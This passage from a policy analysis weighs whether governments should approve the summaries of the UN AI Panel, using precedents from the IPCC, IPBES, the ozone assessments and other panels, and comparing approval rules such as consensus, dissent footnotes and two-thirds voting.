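The sentence on costs still lost its most important words. "Fossil fuels" became "emission-intensive systems", and "is now cheaper" became "may be more expensive". The authors suggested saying instead that maintaining such systems may, in some regions and sectors, cost more than moving to low-emission ones. Delegates approved the paragraph after India and Brazil complained that this favoured developed countries. An official could read the approved wording without realising that it was about coal, oil and gas.

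Governments sometimes let the IPCC name fossil fuels. In Berlin, the draft attributed 80% of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 to burning them, and Saudi Arabia asked to remove the words "fossil fuels". The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that the press would report that a few countries had suppressed a fact. Delegates eventually kept the words and added the longer period Saudi Arabia wanted, agreeing that fossil fuel combustion and industrial processes had contributed about 78% of the increase from 1970 to 2010 and a similar share from 2000 to 2010.

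The two outcomes differ partly because the Berlin sentence described what had already happened, while the Danish sentence implied what governments should do next. Hai finds that fossil fuel producers also got references to the need to phase out fossil fuels removed from the IPCC's sixth round of assessments. This omission mattered later, when critics attacked the United Arab Emirates, the host of the 2023 UN climate summit, over its position on a phase-out. A spokesperson for the summit said that it was simply "quoting the science".

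A panel's finding about who owns the world's AI computing power would be similar to the 78% figure. Governments would be much more likely to remove a passage implying that they should break up or regulate the owners, which would be closer to the Danish proposal.

### Power and wealth in Windhoek

The strongest evidence that governments can approve a finding about concentrated power comes from IPBES. In December 2024, delegates in Windhoek, Namibia, approved the summary of its assessment of transformative change, meaning fundamental changes in how societies think, organise themselves and treat nature. In its media release, IPBES names "the inequitable concentration of power and wealth" as one of three underlying causes of biodiversity loss.

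*社会変革アセスメント 政策決定者向け要約(SPM)概要* (西, 2025), an overview of the summary by Maiko Nishi, one of the assessment's authors, includes the same cause. It is a set of Japanese slides for a briefing on the meeting's results, and it also reproduces a more detailed passage in English. According to the passage, a shrinking number of people are driving a disproportionate share of biodiversity loss, and concentrated power and wealth "can be used to block transformative change". The the second claim is rated "well established", the highest of the confidence terms IPBES uses. In 2021 the richest 1% of people held 39.2% of global wealth and the poorest half held 1.85%, so the average person in the richest 1% had about a thousand times as much as the average person in the poorest half.

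This passage has line numbers, so it probably comes from a working draft, and some of it may have changed before approval. Its heading is "Concentration of power and wealth", without the word "inequitable". If this was the draft, delegates or authors apparently strengthened the finding during the session.

Delegates approved the summary on the last day of an exceptionally difficult meeting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *11th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2024) mentions complaints about a "loss of trust", but it describes the negotiations over a second assessment, on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, as the hardest. In those talks, delegates disagreed about how to refer to countries' different income levels. According to the Bulletin's *IPBES 11 Highlights* (2024), a regional group and several other members objected to wording that singled out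 subsets of developing countries.

At the same meeting, governments argued over labels for groups of countries but accepted a much more radical statement about power, most likely because it blamed no particular state. Inequalities were described as existing "both within and between countries", so every government could think of the powerful as someone else. The draft had one geographical comparison, which gave Europe and North America 84% of the world's "wealth per capita". That figure would have been easy to challenge, because adding up averages per person does not show how much of the world's wealth a region holds.

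The Windhoek meeting is still only one case, and an unusual one. Delegates were discussing an assessment of underlying causes, a subject governments had approved three years earlier when they agreed the assessment's scope. The meeting also took place a month before Donald Trump returned to office. A US delegation under his administration, which has since said it will leave IPBES, might well have objected.

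### What governments might approve

The precedents suggest the following results for the Panel's findings, if governments had to approve them.

| Finding | Closest precedent | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A few places hold most AI computing power | Emissions by economic sector, approved in Berlin | Approved, perhaps with a note on unknown clusters |
| The United States has 75% and China 15% | Country groups and the ten largest emitters, deleted in Berlin | Uncertain, possibly moved to the full report |
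| Concentration could enable authoritarian capture | International cooperation section, cut in Berlin; power and wealth, approved in Windhoek | Replaced with milder wording or deleted |

The percentages are more likely to survive government approval than the emissions figures were in Berlin. Emissions attract blame, and the governments in Berlin expected the data to affect what a new climate agreement would require of them. Computing power is also a source of prestige, so the United States might be happy for the world to read that it has 75%. China could use the same figure to argue that American dominance is the real problem. But if a short summary kept the percentages close to the warning, readers would connect them, and a statement about technological success would begin to look like an accusation. Governments could avoid this by keeping the percentages and removing the warning.

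Most states have no frontier AI and would probably want a strong statement about the gap between them and the states that do. The Panel's executive summary describes most UN members as "dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit" or fully adapt. These states could not override a veto, but there are enough of them to make one embarrassing, which is how 19 governments stopped India from deleting a sentence in 2023. The pressure would be greater than in Berlin, where many developing countries were among the objectors. It might not work on the United States, which was willing to reject most of the Global Environment Outlook in 2025.

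These states might not defend the phrase "authoritarian capture". They lack access to AI and influence over it, and many of their governments might dislike a sentence that treats democratic accountability as the standard. Almost any country could therefore veto the phrase, including one with no AI industry. The governments that wanted a stronger finding about inequality might even trade the political warning for language on building their own capacity. The result could resemble this invented passage.

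> AI computing power and advanced AI development are highly concentrated in a few countries and companies. Many developing countries depend on AI systems they cannot build or inspect, and would benefit from more capacity of their own. Concentration can also make accountability harder.

The second sentence would be popular, and delegates might add examples to it during the session. Wealthy countries would watch it for any suggestion that they should hand over technology. In 2023, according to EcoWatch, the United States opposed a reference to technology transfer that India, Bolivia and China had requested.

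Every part of the invented passage is true, and its wording on dependence is about as strong as the Panel's. But the Panel warned of a danger to democratic accountability that could affect people anywhere, including in the countries that lead in AI, while the invented passage presents concentration mainly as a disadvantage for countries that have too little AI. An American or Chinese official could read it and conclude that their own country was not at risk.

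This prediction would be wrong if governments approved a clear statement that concentrated AI could help someone seize or keep power undemocratically, which would suggest that Windhoek was a better guide than Berlin. It would also be wrong if they refused even the statement that refers to "a small number of countries" without naming them, as they refused Germany's sentence about the ten largest emitters.

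The Panel could improve the warning's chances of approval by defining authoritarian capture and describing how it would happen. It could start from its section on concentration, which mentions "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support", meaning that whoever supplies computing power can threaten to cut it off. If a delegate called the warning speculative, the authors could cite documented cases of such threats, or of governments using AI to monitor and suppress opponents. But citing these cases would make it harder to avoid naming the governments responsible.

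## What government sign-off adds to a report's authority

If governments had to approve the UN AI Panel's summary, it might lose its warning about authoritarian capture. That loss could be worth accepting if governments took the remaining findings more seriously because they had agreed to them. Defenders of approval make a similar case for climate summaries. Mach and colleagues argue that approval builds "joint ownership" of the science between authors and governments, and gives the summary more influence than the much longer report behind it. They add that an approval session may improve governments' understanding even if it barely changes the text. Defenders also argue that governments find it harder to reject findings they have already approved.

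Mach and colleagues measured how approval changed the wording of summaries, but not how it affected their influence. That effect is harder to isolate because IPCC reports also benefit from thousands of reviewers, close links to a UN treaty and a reputation built over more than 30 years. In December 2025, a few governments cited the Global Environment Outlook's lack of an approved summary as a reason to keep it out of a UN decision, which gives defenders of approval some direct support.

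### Which governments share ownership

Approval gives countries with few scientists on the author teams a chance to correct a summary written mostly by people from other countries. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the working group summaries in the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. The United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) write that the Global South often sees "autonomous" science as research by the rich North for the North. Its governments therefore ask for political control near the end of the process. Andresen and colleagues conclude that on highly contested subjects, expert advice needs some political control to be legitimate.

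But governments cannot make much use of this control unless they prepare. Hughes cites an IPCC survey covering its 2001 and 2007 assessments. Of the 19 developing countries and former communist economies that replied, six had not done a government review of any of the reports, compared with one in eight developed countries. The true proportion was probably higher, because so few countries answered. A delegation that arrives without such a review can make only general comments, so in practice it endorses a text other governments have settled.

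The UN AI Panel tries to prevent this imbalance by allowing at most two members of any nationality, or 5% of its seats, whereas the United States supplied 14% of those IPCC summaries' authors. Developing countries would therefore have less need for government approval as a counterweight, though they might still want a say in what the experts write.

### What governments learn

Approval gives officials a strong reason to study a report. A delegation that wants to change the text has to support its proposal with material from the assessment or the IPCC's rules, so well-resourced governments consult experts beforehand. Even a delegate who hopes to weaken a sentence needs to know the evidence for it. The authors' explanations can also change a delegate's mind, as they changed the mind of Kenya's representative in 1995.

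It is less clear whether this knowledge spreads beyond the delegates. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* (Kenny and Geese, 2025) describes a late 2023 survey that asked 100 British members of parliament when global emissions had to peak to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to the IPCC's 2022 report. Given six dates between 2025 and 2050, just under 15% chose the correct answer, 2025, compared with the roughly 17% expected from random guessing. Around a third chose 2040 or later.

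The finding had received headline coverage, and Kenny and Geese picked Britain because they expected its politicians to be relatively well informed. But the survey tested knowledge of only one fact, and it left out both the officials who attend approval sessions and ministers, who by law may not express opinions that differ from government policy. The result still weakens the claim that approval teaches governments the science, because the politicians did no better than the British public.

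People can also learn the science without the power to edit it. In November 2024, before hearing a case on climate change, the judges of the International Court of Justice met past and present IPCC authors for a day to better understand the main findings. In Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (2025), the legal scholar Katalin Sulyok argues that this meeting probably explains why the Court later relied so heavily on science. The UN AI Panel could hold similar briefings for governments. Officials might prepare less carefully than for a session where they could change the text, but governments with few AI specialists could still question the experts.

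### Approved reports in treaty decisions

The International Court of Justice has traced how climate treaties drew on the IPCC's work. Many findings from the first assessment, published in 1990, reappeared in the UN climate convention two years later. The assessment said, for instance, that industrialised countries "should take the lead" because they produced most of the emissions affecting the atmosphere. The IPCC's current rules would probably forbid such a sentence as too prescriptive.

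In 2010 the convention's members agreed in Cancún that the world needed deep emission cuts to keep warming below 2°C, "according to science, and as documented in" the IPCC's fourth assessment. Approval may have helped, since a government that disputed the science in Cancún would have had to explain why it had let the summaries pass in 2007. But the Cancún decision cited the assessment as a whole and did not mention approval.

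The 1990 assessment had much narrower support. Hughes reports that delegates from only 35 countries attended the meeting that approved its summary on physical science. When the IPCC tried to combine the findings of its three working groups, some developing countries refused to join a consensus, and the meeting ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at each other. The IPCC did not write line-by-line approval into its rules until 1993. The convention that drew on this assessment now has 198 parties, so a report can apparently shape a treaty that nearly every country joins even if far fewer governments approved the report.

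Material that governments have not approved line by line can also reach negotiators. A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on limiting emissions contained what became known as the Bali Box, which showed how developed and developing countries might share emission cuts. Negotiators discussed it at the climate talks in Bali that December. The box shaped their discussions, although they eventually rejected its approach.

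The climate treaties also influence the science. In 1998 a body of the climate convention asked the IPCC for a report on forests and land use because governments needed a scientific basis for controversial policies they had already adopted in the Kyoto Protocol. Researchers had paid little attention to the 1.5°C limit before governments included it in the Paris Agreement of 2015 and invited the IPCC to report on it. Negotiators may therefore cite an IPCC report less because governments approved its summary than because governments had asked for the report and had a decision to make.

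### What courts rely on

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on what states are legally required to do about climate change. The court relied mainly on IPCC reports, "which participants agree constitute the best available science". Participants in the hearings included the United States, Russia, China, India, Iran, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Several of these governments had argued over the wording of IPCC summaries for decades, so their agreement is good evidence that governments can dispute a draft and later accept the published report.

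The Court mentioned that member countries review each summary line by line, but it drew no conclusion from this and did not give approval as the reason for its trust. ITLOS (2024), the international tribunal for the law of the sea, came closer to giving that reason in an opinion 14 months earlier. It quoted an IPCC fact sheet that describes government endorsement as "underpinning the report's authority", and observed that no participant had challenged the reports. However, the fact sheet is the IPCC's own account of its authority, and the endorsement it describes covers the accepted chapters as well as the approved summaries.

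Both courts used the chapters freely. The International Court of Justice took figures from the full 2022 report on limiting emissions. Between 1850 and 2019, developed countries produced 57% of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, three developing regions produced 28%, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%. Governments had removed comparisons of this kind from the 2014 summary. The Court also quoted a chapter of the 2018 report on 1.5°C, which stated that this much warming "is not considered 'safe' for most nations". The judges evidently did not require line-by-line approval. They may have been satisfied that governments had accepted the chapters as a whole, or they may have trusted the scientists.

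Some wording from approval sessions did enter the opinion. The Court quoted a headline calling for "deep, rapid, and sustained" emission cuts, probably the one that Switzerland had strengthened in 2023. It also repeated that 42% of historical emissions came after 1990, but left out the 58% that came before, which India had added in the same session. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Judge Nolte cited both figures in a separate declaration to show that recent emissions were of the same order as earlier ones. Judge Yusuf used IPCC data on historical emissions to argue for holding states responsible in proportion to their total emissions since 1850. Facts that delegates add to a summary can therefore enter legal arguments, but judges decide which ones to emphasise.

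National courts seem to differ over why they trust the IPCC. *Science in the courtroom* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 major climate lawsuits and found that courts generally treat IPCC reports as the best evidence, followed by reports from regional and national scientific advisory bodies, then individual peer-reviewed studies. Judges in the Netherlands, France and Germany often emphasise that the IPCC is intergovernmental and that all parties have agreed to its reports. American courts put more weight on neutrality, peer review and the authors' expertise, but they still cite the IPCC often. Columbia Law School's *The Role of Attribution Science in Climate Litigation* counted 49 American decisions that did so.

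Delta Merner, who leads a science centre for climate litigation at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Scientific American that an IPCC passage on climate lawsuits carried weight partly because "all these nations sign off on it". Her centre supplies evidence for these lawsuits, so she has practical experience but is not neutral.

If American judges treated AI reports the same way, government approval would add the least authority in the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. A company might even argue that government edits had made the summary less neutral. Approval could be more useful in European courts. But these are inferences from climate cases. The report in those cases had both thorough peer review and government approval, so judges never had to choose between the two.

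Walker-Crawford and colleagues warn that courts that prefer established findings can fall behind the latest research, because the main IPCC reports appear years apart. A court that waited for an approved AI summary could judge a company's newest system by evidence about much older ones.

### Governments that later reject a report

A government can approve a summary and still distance itself from the report. At the Katowice climate talks in 2018, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, although any of them could have objected to its summary two months earlier. In diplomatic language, welcoming the report would have implied some support for its findings.

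Some governments' refusal to welcome the report did it little lasting damage. Walker-Crawford and colleagues note that a group of older Swiss women relied on it when they sued their government at the European Court of Human Rights. So did young Americans suing the United States, one of the governments that had refused to welcome it. By 2025 the International Court of Justice was quoting the report too. Government approval may have helped the report stay influential, but the sentence the Court quoted came from a chapter rather than the approved summary.

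The American withdrawal of January 2026 went much further. President Trump's memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), ordered agencies to leave 66 bodies as soon as possible, including the IPCC, IPBES and the UN climate convention. He wrote that remaining in them was contrary to American interests and did not dispute any scientific finding. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists national security, prosperity and sovereignty among the reasons. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reports that the White House also accused many of the bodies of promoting "radical climate policies" and "global governance".

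The United States took part in approving IPCC summaries for more than 30 years, but this did not give it enough of a stake to stay in the IPCC. Its withdrawal does not show that it objected to the approval process, because the list of bodies it left also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

Earlier American governments behaved differently. Andresen and colleagues point out that President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol but accepted the science behind it, which fits the defenders' argument quite well. The argument seems to work when a government wants to look consistent, but not when its leaders reject the institution itself and don't want to defend what their predecessors agreed to.

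### The ozone assessments

The treaty on the ozone layer shows that governments can follow scientific advice without approving its wording. Since 1989, three expert panels have assessed the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals that damage it. They report every four years and condense their main findings into a short report, which governments do not approve line by line. The panels are formally subordinate to the treaty's political bodies, but Andresen and colleagues say they have remained scientifically authoritative and politically impartial.

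Governments have repeatedly followed the panels' advice and tightened the treaty's rules. Of the global environmental agreements Andresen and colleagues examined, it was the only one in which decisions followed the science. By contrast, emissions have risen and biodiversity has declined even though governments approve the summaries of the IPCC and IPBES.

But the comparison is not a fair test of approval, because ozone was an easier problem. Relatively few companies made the harmful chemicals, and substitutes were available. Developing countries got money from a dedicated fund and an extra ten years to comply. The United States also pushed for strong rules. Andresen and colleagues think that the design of an advisory body matters but is "seldom decisive", and that political conflict matters more.

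They also suggest that governments give scientists more freedom when a subject is less contested. If so, the ozone reports may have gone without government approval partly because the politics of ozone were mild, and governments may have insisted on approving climate summaries because they expected disputes. The success of the ozone reports would then be weak evidence of how an unapproved report on a more divisive subject would fare.

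AI shares some features with each case.

| Feature | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of the problem | Relatively few producers | Nearly every economy | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Ways to reduce the risk | Substitutes were easily available | Changes to energy, trade and development | Reliable control methods are lacking |
| Role of the United States | Led the push for strong rules | Mostly resisted, now leaving | Voted against the UN AI Panel |
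| Treaty that uses the reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line-by-line approval | No | Yes | No |

Whether a report informs a treaty seems to matter more than the form of its summary. The ozone panels advise governments that meet to set limits on particular chemicals, so their findings have an obvious use. The UN AI Panel presents its annual report to a meeting that sets no comparable limits on AI. Even a fully approved AI summary might have little effect if governments had no decision to base on it.

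A treaty does not guarantee that governments will follow the scientists. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. The ban went further because many governments objected to whaling on principle. A dispute over how much power AI companies should have could also depend on values that no scientific summary can settle.

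### The February 2026 debate

When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel's members in February 2026, the American representative opposed the Panel "with sovereignty in mind". According to the UN, she urged it to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate. She objected to the UN's involvement in AI and, in the UN's account, did not ask for control over the Panel's wording.

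Britain agreed with Cyprus, which spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, that the Panel's legitimacy depended on its independence. Britain added that people would use the reports widely only if they also trusted the Panel's rigour and integrity, and it wanted the Panel to reflect diverse perspectives.

Nobody in the UN's account asked for governments to approve the text of the Panel's reports. Developing countries put more emphasis on inclusion. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked for a fair role for developing countries in governing AI. China wanted the Panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and stages of development, and Iran said developing countries must be heard. Mexico thought the list of members already had a "solid balance".

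These speeches are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a proposal for government approval. Countries that praised the Panel's independence also help approve IPCC summaries, so they don't necessarily see independence and government approval as incompatible. A country might also become less enthusiastic about independence if the Panel published a finding that embarrassed it. The developing countries' demands for inclusion could lead to calls for approval, but more members from those countries or better consultation might also satisfy those demands.

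Ukraine had joined the statement by Cyprus, but it abstained in the vote because of the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Under an approval procedure, Ukraine could challenge any sentence it suspected this expert of influencing. But Russia could challenge sentences too, which would give its government much more direct influence than a single expert has.

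### Sign-off without the United States

If every government except the United States approved a summary, the countries behind it would host only a quarter of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. American officials could describe the summary as the view of countries with little frontier AI, and American companies could ignore it unless another government acted on it in a way that affected them.

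An approved summary could still matter outside the United States. American companies sell their systems abroad, so foreign governments can set conditions on what they buy or allow. A small country might find such conditions easier to defend if it could cite findings that more than a hundred governments had approved. The summary might also be stronger without an American delegation, especially on risks created by American companies, although China and others would still have a veto.

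Offering the United States a veto would probably not be enough to get it to take part. It is leaving the IPCC and IPBES, where it had one. It is also missing from the list of countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, though this does not show that it disputed the findings. The United States has stayed away from, or voted against, bodies that offered governments a veto, bodies that offered an advisory role and bodies that offered no control over the text, so the amount of control does not seem to be what keeps it out.

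The American representative objected to the Panel only "as currently constituted", which could leave room for a different design. If the United States joined on the condition that it could approve every sentence, its agreement would be valuable, particularly on findings about its own companies. But it could also use that veto to remove those findings, or withhold its consent from the whole summary, as it did in Nairobi in 2025.

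A future American government might take another view, which is perhaps the best argument for seeking sign-off from whichever governments will give it. Lawyers still use the 2018 climate report that the United States approved and then declined to welcome, and an AI summary approved under one president could similarly be quoted to the next. But a summary of what AI systems can do might be out of date before the next election, whereas the evidence on 1.5°C of warming was still relevant seven years later.

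## Approval rules between a full veto and no approval

A panel can ask governments to back its summary without giving each of them a veto. The possible rules differ in who can change the experts' text, who can block it, and how much of the disagreement readers can see.

| Rule | Who can change the text | Who can block it | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | Governments, if the authors agree | Any government | Only the agreed text |
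| Advice without approval | The experts | No government | The experts' text, perhaps with a note of disagreement |
| Dissent footnotes | Governments, if the authors agree | No single government | The text and the names of the objectors |
| Two-thirds vote in a council of 40 states | 27 states | 14 states | The text, with footnotes from states that disagree |
| Paired documents | The experts | No government | The experts' summary and a separate government statement |

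The IPCC works by full consensus in practice, although its rules let it publish a disputed sentence with a footnote. The UN AI Panel gives governments less say than any of these rules do, since its founding resolution does not provide for them to comment on a draft.

### Advice and dissent footnotes

Governments already nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, whose chair decides the wording. These advisers will also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice.

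Working through national advisers gives governments some of the involvement that defenders of approval value, while the experts keep control of the text. But it commits governments to very little. Because the government never approved the report, a minister can ignore it without having to explain a change of position, even if the country's adviser promoted it. Readers also learn little about what governments thought of the draft unless an adviser asks for a note.

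Dissent footnotes make disagreement public. The best precedent is the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which 61 governments concluded at a meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008. Its *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary* lists 58 that approved the summary. The other three, Australia, Canada and the United States, "did not fully approve" it and recorded their reservations in an annex. All 61 still supported a statement calling the reports a valuable and important contribution.

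The three governments commented on the summary as a whole in IAASTD's annex, *Reservations on Executive Summary*. Australia wrote that it could not agree with every assertion and option in the report, without saying which ones it rejected. The United States had "specific and substantive concerns" about each of the assessment's reports.

Governments also attached six notes to individual passages, and some of these are more useful. The United States gave its preferred wording for a sentence about opening agricultural markets to foreign competition. Its version starts with the economic benefits, then warns of long-term harm to food security and the environment in countries without basic institutions and infrastructure. Readers can compare this with the approved sentence to see what the argument was about. Botswana only pointed out that one problem was especially serious in sub-Saharan Africa,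 which is hardly a dissent. China, which had approved the summary, joined the United States in denying that one entire section was balanced and comprehensive, in a note that gives no reason.

The Johannesburg meeting shows that a summary can be published with most governments' approval even when a powerful state has reservations about all of it. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a state wants a report to fail, because the United States praised the authors in 2008 and called the reports useful. In 2025, by contrast, it rejected most of the Global Environment Outlook. A hostile government that can choose between a footnote and a veto has no reason to choose the footnote, so footnotes would protect an AI summary only if they replaced the veto.

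An AI panel would also need rules about what a footnote can contain. The authors check the main text against the evidence, but a government could write something false in its own footnote. The panel could require each government to identify the sentence it disputes, propose other wording and cite its evidence, and then let the authors reply briefly.

The prospect of appearing alone in a footnote may deter some governments from objecting, as it deterred Saudi Arabia in 1995. Others seem to want their dissent on record. When governments founded a UN panel on chemicals in June 2025, the United States asked for the meeting's report to include its position on the word "gender", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025).

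### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes combining footnotes with voting. Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative published it while governments were negotiating the UN AI Panel's terms.

Under one proposal, the General Assembly would elect an advisory council of 40 states for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four guaranteed seats, and the rest would be open to any country. By custom, the leading AI countries would always have a place, because the panel would lose credibility without them. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final annual report.

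A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write that report, drawing on the work of four expert panels. The committee would have to reach consensus, but its members would be expected to include every credible position on a disputed question.

The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A state that disliked a sentence could add a dissenting footnote on its own. The council would then approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

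Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to individual paragraphs of a treaty. They modelled the council partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council of 36 states appoints its expert commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-member board approves safety standards. These comparisons are limited because a vote can decide what a safety standard will be but not whether a scientific finding is true.

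They depart from the IPCC's consensus rule mainly for speed, because the panel would have to produce and approve a report every year. They also expect that support from member states would give a report more publicity and influence on policy.

Only the annual report would need the council's approval. The working groups would publish reports every six months and special reports on urgent subjects, and could release a preliminary draft of each once the group had agreed on it. Under this system, experts could have published something like the UN AI Panel's September brief without waiting for governments. Readers could also compare the approved annual report with the working group reports it draws on.

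### How many states it takes

Two-thirds of 40 is 26.7, so it would take 27 states to rewrite a sentence or pass the report. Any 14 states could therefore block the report or stop the other 26 from rewriting a sentence.

The proposal does not specify whether absent or abstaining states count. For important questions, the General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. If the council used that rule and ten states stayed away, 20 could rewrite a sentence and 11 could block the report. Leaving out absent and abstaining states can change the percentage a lot. The 117 states that voted to appoint the UN AI Panel's members were 98% of those voting for or against, but only 61% of the UN's membership.

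The thresholds also matter because states often act in groups. If the council's seats were divided in proportion to the General Assembly's membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would have about 28, one more than it needed to rewrite a sentence. The 58 states that defended the Global Environment Outlook in December 2025 would have about 12, two fewer than they needed to protect one. The guaranteed regional seats would change these numbers somewhat, and the developing countries often disagree with each other.

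A group of 14 states might have more power over individual sentences than the rule formally gives it. It could not rewrite a sentence itself, but it could threaten to vote against the whole report unless the council changed one. The other 26 would then have to choose between a weaker sentence and no annual report. The threat would be less effective than at the IPCC, because the working groups' reports would already be public.

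### The earlier model under each rule

The earlier model of an approval session can show how the rules differ. The draft sentence has a strength of 8, the authors will accept nothing below 5, and the three governments will accept at most 9, 8 and 6. In the harder version, the most reluctant government will accept at most 3 instead of 6. Two of the three governments make a two-thirds majority.

| Rule | Limits of 9, 8 and 6 | Limits of 9, 8 and 3 |
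|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 6 | Deleted |
| Advice without approval | 8 | 8 |
| Dissent footnotes | 8, with a footnote | 8, with a footnote |
| Two-thirds vote | 8, with a footnote | 8, with a footnote |
| Paired documents | 8 from the experts, 6 from governments | 8 from the experts, 3 or nothing from governments |

The table assumes that the advisers do not persuade the experts to change anything. The governments' own statement can fall to 3 because the authors do not have to agree to it.

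Let *q* be the number of governments needed to force a change, and let *g* be the limit of the government in position *q* when they are ranked from most to least reluctant. If fewer than *q* governments object to the draft, it stands. If *q* or more object, they can weaken it only to *g*, because fewer than *q* still object at that strength. The final strength is therefore the smaller of the draft's strength and *g*.

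Under full consensus *q* is 1, so the most reluctant government sets the limit. Under the Oxford proposal *q* is 27, so a single government can't change the sentence, however strongly it objects, but a large bloc can. Suppose some of the 40 states will accept at most 3 and the rest will accept 9.

| States that accept at most 3 | Result under the Oxford proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | The sentence stays at 8, with footnotes |
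| 14 to 26 | The sentence stays at 8, but these states can block the whole report |
| 27 or more | These states can rewrite the sentence to a strength of 3 |

With 27 objectors, majority rule could do more damage than a veto. A sentence with a strength of 3 would contradict the evidence, because 3 is below the authors' minimum. Under full consensus, the authors could refuse that wording and the sentence would be dropped, but under the Oxford proposal, two-thirds of the council could overrule them.

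The experts would have no right to add a footnote, although the proposal's separate advisory councils for industry and civil society could each add one if their members were unanimous. A simple improvement would be to let the experts footnote any amendment they considered wrong. Requiring every amendment to match the working groups' reports would be a stronger safeguard.

A two-thirds rule would probably have saved the summary of the Global Environment Outlook. About 70 countries took part in Nairobi, so about 24 would have had to vote against the summary to block it. Press accounts name only six that objected to the disputed passages, though there may have been others.

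The rule would best protect AI findings that only a few states object to, even if those states are powerful. A sentence naming an American company would probably stay in with a US footnote, unless the United States found 13 allies willing to block the report. The phrase "authoritarian capture" would be at greater risk of removal because many more governments might object to it.

### What the chemicals panel chose

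Governments considered allowing votes when they set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution in Uruguay in June 2025, two months before they created the UN AI Panel. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some delegates wanted votes as a last resort, and one noted that this could stop governments from using consensus as a veto. Many others rejected votes on matters of substance, and one argued that voting on science would undermine the panel's legitimacy.

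The opponents of voting won. Governments agreed that decisions on substance would require consensus and that they could vote only on procedure. Changing the rules would also require consensus, so a single government could keep its veto indefinitely.

A majority can be wrong about the evidence, which is a reason against voting on science. Consensus does not solve this problem, because one government's refusal to accept a finding is no better evidence against it than 27 votes would be.

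The agreement on consensus did not help the panel get started. Its first plenary met in Geneva in February 2026 with 127 members and no adopted rules of procedure. By Friday, delegates had agreed on only 12 of the 50 rules, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). Colombia proposed using the UN Environment Assembly's rules for that session, and many members supported the proposal. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed it, as did Russia, Brazil and several others. Delegates never voted on it, and the meeting ended without an agenda, a trust fund or a date for the next session.

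Governments have not yet settled how they will approve this panel's reports. *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026), by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, noted before the session that negotiators had not yet covered the whole draft procedure for preparing and clearing reports. Representatives of ninety members met informally in Bangkok in October to discuss the rules of procedure. The Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) announces an online session on the results for 14 December, before the plenary resumes.

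The IPCC's experience suggests that governments may not use a right to vote even when they have one. When delegates cannot settle a procedural question by consensus, the IPCC's principles, reproduced by the Geneva Environment Network (2023), apply the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. Yet in October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa again failed to agree on when the next three reports should appear. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that they reduced seven options to four before the chair suspended the session. Delegates might have disputed whether the timetable was a procedural question, since it affects which reports will be ready for the global stocktake.

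An AI panel run by a government plenary could lose years this way. One observer in Geneva thought the chemicals panel might "very ambitiously" deliver its first assessments in 2030, five years after its creation. The UN AI Panel published its preliminary report about ten months after the General Assembly created it.

### A separate government statement

Governments could also leave the experts' summary unchanged and publish their own statement beside it. They have already done something similar at the AI summits, issuing declarations after the International AI Safety Report came out. Environment ministers also welcomed the launch of the Global Environment Outlook in their December 2025 declaration. But these declarations do not respond to the experts' findings one by one.

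If the experts' report and the governments' response were paired more closely, governments would have to state which of the main findings they accepted, which they disputed and why. The experts could publish on time, and the response could follow weeks later. No government could weaken the experts' warning, and those that accepted it would still be on record as agreeing.

If governments wrote their own statement on the experts' findings, they would probably negotiate it by consensus and might avoid the most awkward ones. A busy official might read only that statement, because it would look more authoritative, and miss the same warnings that an approved summary would have left out. Printing each finding in the experts' words above the governments' response would make any omission obvious.

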